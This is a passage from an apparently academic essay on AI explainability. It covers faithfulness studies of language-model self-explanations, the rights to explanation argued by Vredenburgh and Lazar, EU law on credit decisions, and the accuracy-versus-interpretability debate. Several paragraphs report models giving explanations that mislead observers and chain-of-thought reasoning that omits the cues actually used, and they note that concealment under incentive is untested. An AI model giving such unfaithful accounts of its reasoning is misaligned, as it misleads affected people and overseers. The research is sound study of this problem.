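The gain varied widely by subject. Across all models, it was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for dilemmas in which a car must hit one group of pedestrians or another. On those dilemmas, explanations from the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 made observers' predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would also drive straight on when the researchers swapped the two groups,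 but it chose to swerve and again killed the men.

Bias of this kind did not usually cause the misleading explanations. On questions about income, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. Inconsistency in the models' answers does not fully account for the problem either. Qwen 3 32B sometimes answers the same question differently, so even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would make some mistakes. That observer could still reach a gain of 77.8%, more than twice what the explanations achieved.

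### What the observers learned, and who they were

Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. This brings faithfulness close to understanding, which Speith and colleagues measure partly by the ability to predict. A faithfulness score therefore depends partly on the observer, and even a perfectly accurate explanation would score zero if it were in a language the observer could not read.

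The two observers that predicted best without explanations improved by about 5 percentage points with explanations, and the other three by 11 or 12. All five tended to expect a different answer when the case changed slightly, even if the model's answer stayed the same. The explanations helped partly by correcting this bias in the observers. One of them made the mistake in 35.4% of such cases without explanations and 18.2% with them.

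It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from a model's access to its own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's reasoning. Self-explanations still did better in all five families of models, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged self-knowledge, and the advantage is statistically solid. But for GPT-5 models the gains were 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models, and the relative gap was similar or smaller in the other families. A sensible explanation from a model without access to the original reasoning therefore provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

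The observers were language models, so the study does not show what people would learn. People may know more about lending or medicine than the models did, read less carefully, or be swayed by an explanation that matches their own views, as the law students were. Mayne and colleagues had good reason to use models, which can make hundreds of thousands of predictions. But a lender would still have to test its customers to find out whether they understand a letter.

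### Does written reasoning reveal more than an explanation?

A language model's chain of thought is not always a complete record of how it reached its answer. Researchers have often tested this by planting a cue that favours one answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models do not always mention the cues they use. Mayne and colleagues argue that these tests become less informative as models improve, because the cues influence newer models less often. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

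Mayne and colleagues compared the reasoning of the Qwen 3 models, which they could read in full, with the explanations the models wrote for users. Both helped observers predict the models' answers, but the explanations helped more. This doesn't prove that the explanations were closer to the models' computation. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so observers may have had trouble finding the relevant parts of the reasoning. Text can score low on a measure of what observers learn either because it is wrong or because it is hard to read.

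The experiment also gave the models no obvious reason to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues say it is unknown whether explanations would stay faithful if a model had an incentive to conceal its reasons. They add that their measure is an average, which may not be enough where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

### Testing the ability that matters

These experiments are a strong reason not to treat people's feeling that they understand a system as evidence that they do. Chromik and colleagues' participants felt that they understood more after seeing explanations, but they answered about a third of the questions correctly. Asking people whether an explanation is clear can still reveal that it is unclear, but if they say it is clear, that is much weaker evidence that they understand the system.

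The evidence favors accounts that require people to use what they have learned, since these accounts predict that people's feeling of understanding will sometimes not match what they can do. Speith and colleagues cite Rozenblit and Keil's work as a precedent for measuring understanding by what people can do. But the experiments also show that doing well at one task doesn't mean a person will do well at another. People who could see the weights of a two-feature price model were better at predicting its prices but worse at correcting its mistake. Similarly, an auditor who can predict the decisions of a lender's model may not be able to spot an unfair refusal.

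The price experiments raise a harder problem for these accounts. A short note about an unusual apartment removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights. The note gave participants no new information about the model, so it is odd to say that they understood it better afterward. More plausibly, they could already have seen that the price was wrong but had not used that ability. A test of abilities measures attention as well as understanding, so a person who fails may need a reminder to pay attention rather than a better explanation.

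The choice of test cases also matters. If Lakkaraju and Bastani had asked their students only to predict the model's verdicts on real defendants, those given the misleading rules could have scored over 98%. To expose the false belief, a tester would have to ask about two defendants who differ only in race. Someone who predicts ordinary cases correctly can anticipate the system, but testing whether she knows why it decides as it does requires cases where the possible reasons would lead to different verdicts.

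A lender could run such a test before it sends out any letters. It would give a draft to a sample of customers, ask them which changes would get the applicant a loan, and check their answers against the model. A second group would answer without the letter, so that the lender could measure how much the letter helped. If the letter gave the three additive figures, many people in the first group would probably choose lower debt and a higher income. The lender would then learn that customers had found the letter clear but had chosen the wrong changes after reading it.

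## Does scrutinising or contesting a decision require understanding it?

An applicant who plans to reapply for a loan needs to know which changes would get her approved. If she thinks the lender was wrong to refuse her, she may want to contest the refusal, which means challenging it before someone who can change it. She could ask for a review without knowing anything about the lender's model, but she would have no answer if the reviewer asked what was wrong with the decision.

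Auditors and courts have a similar problem when they scrutinise a system to check whether its decisions are correct, fair and lawful. If nobody can do this without understanding the decisions, there is a strong reason to define explainability by understanding. If accurate records are enough, the case for putting accuracy first is stronger.

### Vredenburgh: informed self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations of decisions that seriously affect them. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs because of its scores and could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

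Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To establish one, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, that nothing else would protect that interest as effectively, and that the burdens it imposes are tolerable for everyone.

The interest is in what she calls informed self-advocacy, a group of three abilities:

- representation, or telling decision-makers about one's interests and values, for instance when they write the rules;
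- agency, or adjusting one's behaviour to the rules in order to reach one's goals;
- accountability, or getting decision-makers to correct mistakes and unfairness.

Agency depends on accountability. People have little reason to spend years building a credit history if a clerk's error could wipe it out and nobody would correct the error.

Vredenburgh thinks these abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare agencies. The people in charge may decide for bad reasons, and they know little about the lives of the people affected. She compares the victims of opaque algorithms to Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge, so he cannot obey the rules or answer the accusation.

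One objection is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing to contest a decision, which is easier to provide than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. The applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal equal employment agency. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have complained, because they would not have seen that anything was wrong. To see that a feature is irrelevant to a job, people usually need to know why the employer thinks it is relevant.

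The reply shows that explanations make challenges much easier, but Behm contested his rejections without one. Vredenburgh herself says only that explanations are "typically necessary". *No right to an explanation* goes further and rejects a right to an explanation in most cases.

Explanations have to be true, because false ones lead people to change the wrong things or overlook the real unfairness. They also have to be intelligible, or people cannot use them. The remaining condition is that they be affordable to provide. Tailoring an explanation to each person would be very expensive, so Vredenburgh asks instead for a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, with experts who help people use it free of charge.

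An Australian scandal shows how useful a general description of an algorithm can be. The government used an algorithm to decide who had been overpaid welfare benefits, and the algorithm assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. If someone earned $26,000 in half a year and then claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing, the algorithm would assume that she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits, and would send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

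Vredenburgh would also let organisations explain a complex algorithm through simpler rules that are only approximately true of it. Such an explanation could mislead someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose the lender explained its refusals with the points rule, under which it refuses anyone with two or more drawbacks. An applicant whose only drawback is a short credit history would conclude that the lender had miscounted. She would then complain about an error it had not made, instead of objecting that the model refuses everyone with a short history. Vredenburgh accepts that simple rules cannot describe some systems accurately. If such a system imposes serious harms or decides who gets things they are entitled to, and people cannot learn how to comply with its rules, she thinks the right to explanation forbids using it.

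### Lazar: explanations owed to the public

Vredenburgh's argument concerns what decision-makers owe the people they decide about. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that decision-makers also owe explanations to the wider public, even when the person affected has no complaint.

Lazar's argument starts from the power that an agency has when it uses software to allocate welfare, or a company has when it decides which posts people see. Both can shape people's lives in ways those people cannot reciprocate. Lazar thinks this kind of power is in tension with individual liberty, equality between citizens and collective self-government, even when it is used wisely. He therefore argues that, as well as achieving good results, the powerful must follow proper procedures and have the authority to decide, which he thinks has to come from democratic authorisation.

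Lazar then argues for a publicity requirement. When people use power to govern others and the stakes are high, any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether they are acting properly and with authority. He imagines a town that lets a computer choose 100 special litter constables in secret and keeps no record of the choice. When one of them orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident cannot tell whether the order comes from a real constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. Similarly, a rule cannot limit the powerful if nobody can tell whether they are following it.

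People can find these things out only if the powerful can explain their decisions. Lazar defines explaining as giving an audience information that enables it to reach a "justified understanding".

This requires less than it may seem to, because Lazar is mainly concerned with whole systems rather than single decisions, and explanations need only be available on request. Citizens need to know which rules a network applies, what data its makers trained it on, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a tiny change in the input would reverse a decision, and who was responsible for it. They do not have to know how the network calculates.

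Lazar considers the objection that accuracy matters more, since patients would choose a mysterious treatment that works over a less effective one that doctors can explain. (Most of Boge's conference attendees rejected the safer surgical robot, which suggests that many patients would choose differently.) He replies that medicine is a special case, because researchers can test treatments in trials and patients have good reason to trust their doctors, who want the same outcome. But when a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he will reoffend, nobody learns whether he would have. Similarly, a lender cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

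Lazar's argument is most convincing for governments and for platforms with millions of users. A small lender with many competitors also has power over its applicants, but it is less clear that it governs them.

### Reasons that are true and understandable

A lender can find a plausible reason for almost any refusal, so defenders of the understanding-based account require a justification to give the actual reasons for the decision, in terms the affected person can understand.

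If the lender gives the wrong reasons, or only some of them, the applicant may waste her challenge. Suppose it tells her only that her income was too low, and she proves that a clerk mistyped it, but the model would still reject her application with the correct income. She would have refuted the stated reason without changing the decision. If she cannot understand the reasons, she cannot argue against them.

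An explanation can meet both requirements and still give bad reasons. An accurate and clear account might show that the lender marked her down for her ethnicity, which would give her grounds to challenge the decision and leave the lender without a justification. Lazar likewise denies that the powerful can satisfy the public just by showing that a decision was right. That would not show how they reached it or whether they had the authority to make it, and people may need explanations most when a decision was wrong.

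### What the applicant would have to know

How much a challenger needs to understand depends on what she claims.

| Claim | Example | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | "My credit history is ten years long" | Which facts about her the lender used, and whether correcting them would change the result |
| Unfair rule | "You should not refuse people just because they moved here recently" | What the rule is, and why the lender thinks it is justified |
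| Unlawful ground | "You refused me because of my ethnicity" | Whether the decision depended on her ethnicity, either directly or through facts that reveal it |

She can find a factual error with almost no understanding of the model, by reading the data the lender holds about her. It is harder to show that the error mattered. If the lender has wrongly recorded a short credit history, correcting this lowers her score only to 0.85. If it is wrong about her debt instead, the correct score is 0.60. The model would refuse her in either case. But if the lender is wrong about both, her score should have been 0.20 and the lender should have approved her. She might correct one error, hear that she is still refused, and stop looking. She has to know that the model can refuse her in two separate ways to see why a second correction could succeed.

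To challenge an unfair rule, the applicant first has to know that it exists. If the lender's letter lists "length of credit history" among three reasons, she cannot tell that a short history is enough for a refusal by itself. She also needs to know the lender's reason for the rule. Without it, she can say little more than that the rule seems unfair. If the lender says that people with short histories default more often, she can ask for the evidence or offer records from her previous country.

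An unlawful ground is the hardest to detect from a single explanation. Even if the lender's model has no information about ethnicity, it may rely on other facts that reveal it. Similarly, rules that left out race could match the biased bail model that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students. Lazar notes that an investigator therefore cannot test for discrimination just by changing a person's recorded race. The investigator has to compare many applicants.

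Vredenburgh describes an official rule of thumb in American employment law: it is evidence of discrimination if an employer hires members of a protected group at less than about 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The employer must then justify its practice. A challenger can therefore begin with statistics, knowing nothing about how the system works, and obtain an explanation through the challenge.

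### Contesting without opening the black box

Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations also give people grounds to contest a decision, because they reveal which outside facts it depended on.

They demonstrated this with a model that scored people on their grades, law school admission test and race. For each of five people, they looked for a small change that would have produced an average score. A different test result was enough for three of them. The other two would have had an average score if they had done better on the test and "were 'white'". Anyone who read these explanations could see that the score depended on race, which is often an unlawful ground for a decision. But the method revealed this because race was one of the model's inputs. If the model had inferred race from an address, the counterfactual might have mentioned only the address.

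Counterfactuals can also show people which records to check. An applicant who reads that she would have got the loan with a longer history and lower debt knows to check what the lender has recorded about both. She wouldn't know that her recorded income could matter too unless she also saw the other small counterfactual, in which she has a longer history and a higher income.

What she needs to know also depends on how the lender handles the challenge. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities under European data protection law:

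- a person makes a new decision and ignores the model;
- a person makes a new decision after considering the model's assessment, the applicant's objections or both;
- a person checks the data and the processing, and the model then decides again;
- the model decides again and nobody else is involved.

If a person makes the second decision from scratch, an explanation of the first has no effect on it. Otherwise, an explanation could help the applicant identify wrong data or a bad inference. Wachter and colleagues conclude that explanations are helpful but not necessary for contesting a decision.

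This is right about fresh decisions, but an applicant who does not know why the lender refused her may see no point in asking for one. A fresh decision also does not change the model, so the lender will refuse the next applicant with the same drawbacks.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but only a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble, mentions an explanation "of the decision reached". In 2017, Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision, and thought a company could meet its duties with a general overview of its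 system.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, reached a different conclusion on 27 February 2025. Its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the dispute. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to tell the customer.

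The Court of Justice answered that a firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in such a way that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, so a letter attributing the decision to job changes would break the law if the model had no data on them, however clear the letter was. The rest requires the explanation to be understandable. The Court added that merely communicating an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation, so the lender could not comply by sending the applicant its model's weights. According to the press release, the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge" the decision. This is the link between explanation and contestation that Wachter and colleagues could not find in the regulation's text.

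The Court also suggested that a firm could tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, although the judgment departs from their reading of the GDPR.

Surrogates fit less well, because a lender that sends applicants the points rule is describing a procedure it does not apply. The lender might argue that the rule conveys the principles behind its model, but an applicant for whom the rule gives the wrong answer could easily dispute this. The lender can confirm a counterfactual by running the model, although a single one may not show the applicant how the model used all her data.

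The EU's Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 of the AI Act also provide for explanations. EU countries have had to apply the directive's rules since 20 November 2026. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides a right to an explanation, so Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that people who are refused credit must rely on the directive.

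| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
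| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system that the Act lists, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 covers the whole procedure as well as the model. If an employer rejects a job candidate after reading a system's ranking, the candidate can ask what part the ranking played and what else counted against her. An attribution for the ranking alone would not be enough, because it would leave out how the employer used it.

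### Do current explanation methods meet the standard?

Górski argues that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with the law but the consumer learns nothing she can use. Some companies disclose too little, for example only that they used a black box. Others disclose formulas and weights without connecting them to the consumer's situation.

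In one of Górski's examples, a 55-year-old applicant learns from a feature attribution that his age contributed 40% towards his rejection, and from a counterfactual that the lender would have approved him at 50 or younger. Górski accepts that such explanations could help the applicant argue in court that the model discriminates by age. But the applicant cannot learn from them whether the lender was entitled to count his age against him, or what its reasons were.

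Górski therefore prefers "justifiable AI". He draws on a distinction between how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification). A judge may first reach a verdict by intuition but must defend it in writing with law and evidence. Górski thinks a lender should likewise defend a refusal of credit in legal terms. The Consumer Credit Directive provides a standard by requiring lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a person's finances that is necessary and proportionate. An applicant who learned that a model had scored her on her social contacts could argue that the lender had broken this rule.

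Górski is persuasive about what consumers need, but the comparison with judges has a limit. An appeal court can overturn a verdict if the reasons for it are bad, whereas an applicant can refute a lender's justification that has no connection to its model, and the model will keep rejecting similar applicants. Górski's own conclusion avoids this problem because he interprets the right to explanation as covering both a technical explanation and a legal justification.

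*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) proposes a way to rank explanation methods by how well their properties match those that the AI Act's provisions call for. No numerical measures of these properties work for every method, so the assessment starts with qualitative judgements. A company could use such a ranking to choose a method, but it would still have to test whether the explanations were true of its own model and whether the people who received them could use them.

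### Knowing how a system works and knowing why it is used

Górski's complaint about technical explanations has some support from specialists in public-sector AI. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design from European universities and public institutions. The experts sorted 40 cards that named ways of explaining or contesting decisions. They also discussed a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm from the perspectives of the agency and of a fictional claimant whom the algorithm had flagged.

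From the interviews, Schmude and colleagues distinguish descriptive explainability (how a system works) from normative explainability (the norms and reasons behind its decisions and use). One expert said people cannot contest a system without knowing what it is, what it is for and how it works. But another pointed out that describing a system does not show that its decision is correct or legitimate. Suppose the claimant learns that the algorithm flagged her because her income varies from month to month. To contest the flag, she also needs to know why the agency treats varying income as suspicious.

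The experts thought that collective challenges could achieve more than individual ones. If the claimant wins her appeal, the agency clears her name, but the algorithm keeps flagging others like her. A group of claimants could dispute the policy itself, although the experts thought this kind of action was still underexplored in EU law. They also doubted that explanations would help much if an agency had designed a system to punish people, if it singled out vulnerable groups, or if people had no accessible way to complain outside the courts.

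Explanations can also prevent challenges. A claimant who sees that an unwelcome decision was acceptable has less reason to appeal. But one expert expected institutions that explained their decisions properly to be overwhelmed by requests and appeals.

These opinions come from a small group that the researchers found partly through their own contacts. Interviews with people who had actually contested a decision would be better evidence of what they needed to know.

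### Contestation as an exchange of arguments

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a person might contest, and each requires a different amount of understanding. Its example is a simple two-step loan model. The model counts applicants as continuously employed if they have a job and have taken no career breaks, then lends only to those applicants.

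| What the person contests | Need for an explanation |
|---|---|
| The output | She can object to the refusal whatever the reason for it. If she knows that career breaks were the reason, she can add that her employer encouraged her to take them for training |
| The reasoning behind the output | She needs to see the steps. If her breaks were parental leave, she can object that the model is biased against parents because it does not count them as continuously employed |
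| The whole model | A regulator or bank manager needs an explanation that covers every case, and could then object to the definition of continuous employment |

A person can therefore dispute a result without understanding how it was reached, but she needs to know the reasoning to dispute it. A feature attribution would show the applicant that career breaks counted against her, but not that the model had used them to determine whether she was continuously employed.

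Leofante and colleagues also criticise counterfactual explanations that tell people how to get a different result. Such advice does not account for the fact that the decision may have been mistaken, perhaps because the data were wrong. It is also "one-shot", since the person cannot ask a follow-up question, and it does not show the steps that led to the output. The first criticism is less fair to Wachter and colleagues, who expected people to use counterfactuals to find errors in their data.

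Leofante and colleagues want a system that can explain its decisions, receive a person's grounds for objecting, discuss them with her, and make corrections if she succeeds. In the loan example, the correction might be to add an exception for parental leave to the rule about career breaks. They propose building such systems with computational argumentation, a branch of AI in which programs represent arguments and objections and work out which conclusions survive. The lender might argue that the applicant's career breaks mean she has not been continuously employed. She could object that parental leave should not count, and the lender could reply. If her objection survived, the system would revise its decision.

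An exchange like this would give her a much better chance than a single letter. But the replies would have to be faithful, or she might refute reasons that played no part in the decision. The program also cannot settle every dispute. Whether parental leave should count as a break is a question of law and fairness, so someone with authority over the lender's rules has to decide how much weight her objection deserves.

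### Who has to do the understanding

A person contesting a decision can get help from someone who understands it better. Vredenburgh describes an Indiana programme that automated welfare decisions. Claimants received notices that said "failure to cooperate", which could mean a missing document or signature. Previously, they could have called a caseworker to find out what was missing, but now they had nobody to ask. Vredenburgh wants experts to fill this role free of charge. These experts would also hear from many people about the same institution, so they could notice patterns that no single person could see. In the Stanford HAI interview *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), she suggested that everyone might have a representative with a duty to look after their interests in how others use their data.

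A court or regulator can sometimes do part of the scrutiny. Under the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much of it the applicant may see. The court or regulator may then understand the decision better than the applicant does.

Even with help from an adviser or a court, the applicant has to understand something herself. She has to suspect that the decision was wrong before she will look for an adviser, and she may be the only one who knows the facts that would change it. For example, her bank in another country may hold ten years of records showing that she always repaid her debts. She would mention them only if she knew they mattered, and her adviser would ask about them only after learning that a short credit history alone can lead to a refusal.

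## Should understanding be the main value of explanations?

A loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal has to understand something about it. But she might have nothing to contest if someone had made sure the lender's model was accurate and fair before it was used. Some philosophers conclude that testing a system matters more than explaining it. Others still want people to understand AI systems, but doubt that the burden of understanding them should fall on the person who gets the bad result, or that she most needs an explanation of her own case.

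### Fairness and justification by other means

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people who ask for interpretable algorithms usually want something else, such as justified and non-discriminatory decisions. Interpreting the algorithm is one way to get these, but Krishnan thinks that people who treat the lack of interpretability as the problem overlook the other ways.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes her alternatives. An investigator can detect discrimination by comparing a model's outcomes for different groups, and developers have techniques for reducing bias in models they cannot interpret. For example, a regulator could find that a lender refuses recent immigrants unusually often without knowing that its model refuses everyone with a short credit history. To justify relying on a model, a decision-maker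 needs only evidence that it is reliable enough.

Krishnan also doubts that looking inside a network would justify its output. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of her paper, she compares this to asking a person why they gave an answer and being told which of their neurons fired.

This is a fair criticism of explanations that only trace signals through a network, but her proposal about discrimination is incomplete. If the lender refuses immigrants more often, it may answer that they have shorter credit histories and that people with short histories default more. To judge that answer, the regulator must find out how the model uses credit history. Comparing groups helps her find what to investigate, but she still needs an explanation to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

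### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Theories can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed it didn't.

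London infers that where people know little about the causes of disease, doctors should put accuracy ahead of explanation. A less accurate system misses more illnesses and sends more people for tests they don't need, and doctors have a duty to prevent such harm. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) report in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients can expect benefits that offset the risks. They also mention a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than elsewhere.

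Durán and Jongsma reached a similar conclusion in 2021. They call their view computational reliabilism. As Buijsman describes it, people are justified in believing an AI system's results if a reliable process produces them. A doctor could therefore trust a reliable system's recommendation for a dose of chemotherapy without knowing the reasons for it. A high test score isn't enough to make a system reliable. A program that predicted criminality from photographs of faces might score well but still be unreliable, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality.

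This stricter standard makes the view more plausible, but it also makes some understanding necessary again. Anyone can tell that the face program relies on faces, since it receives nothing else. But someone had to discover that the pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk before doctors could object.

The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot explain how it works, but she can explain that she chose it because the patient has a mood disorder and lithium has helped people with that disorder. A doctor who passes on a network's recommendation may be able to say only that the network is usually right. London could reply that this too is evidence from testing, which is fair if researchers have tested the network on similar patients.

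Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that London's examples count against a complete ban on opaque systems, but argue that a more accurate system doesn't always make patients healthier, because doctors may ignore a system they cannot follow or misread its output. In one study they cite, some medical staff wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas in an image, and one said it didn't have to be very accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard conclude that preferring accurate black boxes could itself be a lethal prejudice. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote likewise treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it could stop a model from working in new settings or stop doctors from making good decisions with it.

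### Taylor: judging results instead of reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is more sympathetic to people who want explanations, but argues that they often cannot get the kind they want. They want to check whether a decision was fair, keep control of their own lives, or find out whether a system harms society. To serve these purposes, an explanation must identify in enough detail something that made a difference to the decision.

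Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. That reason may be all she needs to know if she only wants to succeed next time, but to judge whether the bank is fair, she also has to know why loan history counts. It might be a sign that people borrow responsibly, or it might count only because it correlates with wealth, in which case the bank could be entrenching inequality.

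People may be unable to tell what made the difference to a complex model's output. The model also has no reasons of its own, and Taylor thinks asking it for reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained. The company that uses the model does have reasons, but often keeps them secret. A right to explanation would require companies to be far more open than bank managers and actuaries ever had to be, which Taylor thinks makes the right harder to defend.

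She recommends judging automated decisions by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich or makes it harder for poor people to get ahead, people have grounds to act against it, whatever the cause. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

Outcomes are good evidence of unfairness to groups, but the loan applicant could not learn from a table of refusal rates which changes would get her approved, or whether the lender had mixed up her file. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy and the other things people want from explanations.

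A legislature can end a company's secrecy, but not a network's complexity. Taylor accepts that people can reasonably ask a company for its reasons once the company becomes more open. The lender's model would still be opaque, but the lender could say why it lets a short credit history count against people.

### Accurate advice and poor decisions

Buijsman replies to the critics that even if only outcomes matter, those outcomes also depend on what people do with an AI system's advice. The system rarely makes a serious decision alone and usually advises a person instead.

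He cites a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They first decided alone, then could change their answers after seeing the verdict of an AI system that was 86% accurate. The control group was right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it. When people disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If people had accepted the system's answer in 28% of disagreements, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy should have risen by 28% of the gap between 55.5% and 86%, or about 8.5 percentage points. Either they accepted its answer much more often when it was wrong, or it was wrong about an unusual number of the reviews they saw. The study still shows that people can ignore good advice, but it may exaggerate how much accuracy they lost by doing so.

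People can also rely on a system too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Those using a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those using one with 75% accuracy. They also spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks, which suggests they left more of the work to the system. More experienced recruiters did better with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one, and the study found them more likely to think for themselves.

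Telling people how accurate a system is may not solve the problem. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman cites, participants who had read that a system was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who had read that it was 60% accurate still agreed with it 75% of the time.

These results are a good reason not to choose a system by its accuracy alone, but they do not show that opaque systems always make decisions worse. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, people have no outcome-based reason to replace it with a less accurate process that they can explain.

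### Would explanations have helped?

Neither study shows that explanations would have improved the decisions. Buijsman gives results only for the control group in the hotel study, so his figures do not compare people who saw explanations with people who did not. The recruiters seem to have stopped paying attention, and they might have skipped an explanation too. Regular feedback on their mistakes might have worked as well.

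Buijsman acknowledges that in studies, showing people feature attributions or counterfactuals with an AI's output improves their decisions little, if at all. He replies that people in these studies are also no better at predicting the system's outputs, so the explanations probably failed to make them understand it. If so, the studies are poor evidence about the effects of understanding.

The apartment-price experiments are harder to dismiss, because the people who best predicted the model's prices were worse at correcting its mistake.

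Buijsman has better support from a few studies in which explanations designed to make an AI's answers easy to check reduced overreliance and improved performance. In a 2024 experiment, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers with or without explanations. Those who saw no explanations relied on the chatbot more, and kept doing so after it became less accurate.

But an explanation can help people check an answer without revealing how the system reached it. A chatbot could support its solution to a puzzle with a proof that it didn't use to find the solution, and the proof would be just as useful to someone checking the solution. The evidence therefore favours explanations that show whether an output is right, even though they may leave people with little understanding of the system.

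### Keeping AI at a distance from the decision

Buijsman doesn't conclude that high-stakes uses of AI must wait until researchers can explain every system. He thinks people need to be able to explain the final decision, and that organisations can often arrange this even if the AI is opaque. He gives three examples:

- An AI system suggests possible diagnoses for a patient who may have sepsis, and tests that would help to decide between them. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results, and can explain it without mentioning the AI.
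- One radiologist and one AI system check breast scans independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either finds something suspicious, the patient has further tests.
- An insurer's AI system approves claims that score highly enough. An employee evaluates every other claim without help from the AI, and so can explain any rejection.

A lender could take the same approach as the insurer. The lender's model would approve three of the eight applications in the table of scores, and a loan officer who had not seen the scores would decide the other five. If she refused an applicant, she could give her own reasons and answer questions about them.

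The officer would still know that the model had not approved the application, which might influence her. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, so her explanation might not be faithful either. And the lender would save less labour than it hoped, because most kinds of application in the table would still need a person. But the proposal avoids the difficulty of explaining a black box to people who are about to defer to it. It also fits Blackman's review of the medical debate. Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that nobody can explain.

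### Letting experts understand on other people's behalf

Other critics agree that somebody should understand AI systems but would not leave that task to the people affected. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) argue that individual rights in privacy law have placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which information about an algorithm gives people the illusion of a remedy but no real help. They would keep individual rights but pay more attention to other measures, such as impact assessments, review by courts, and agencies that act for users.

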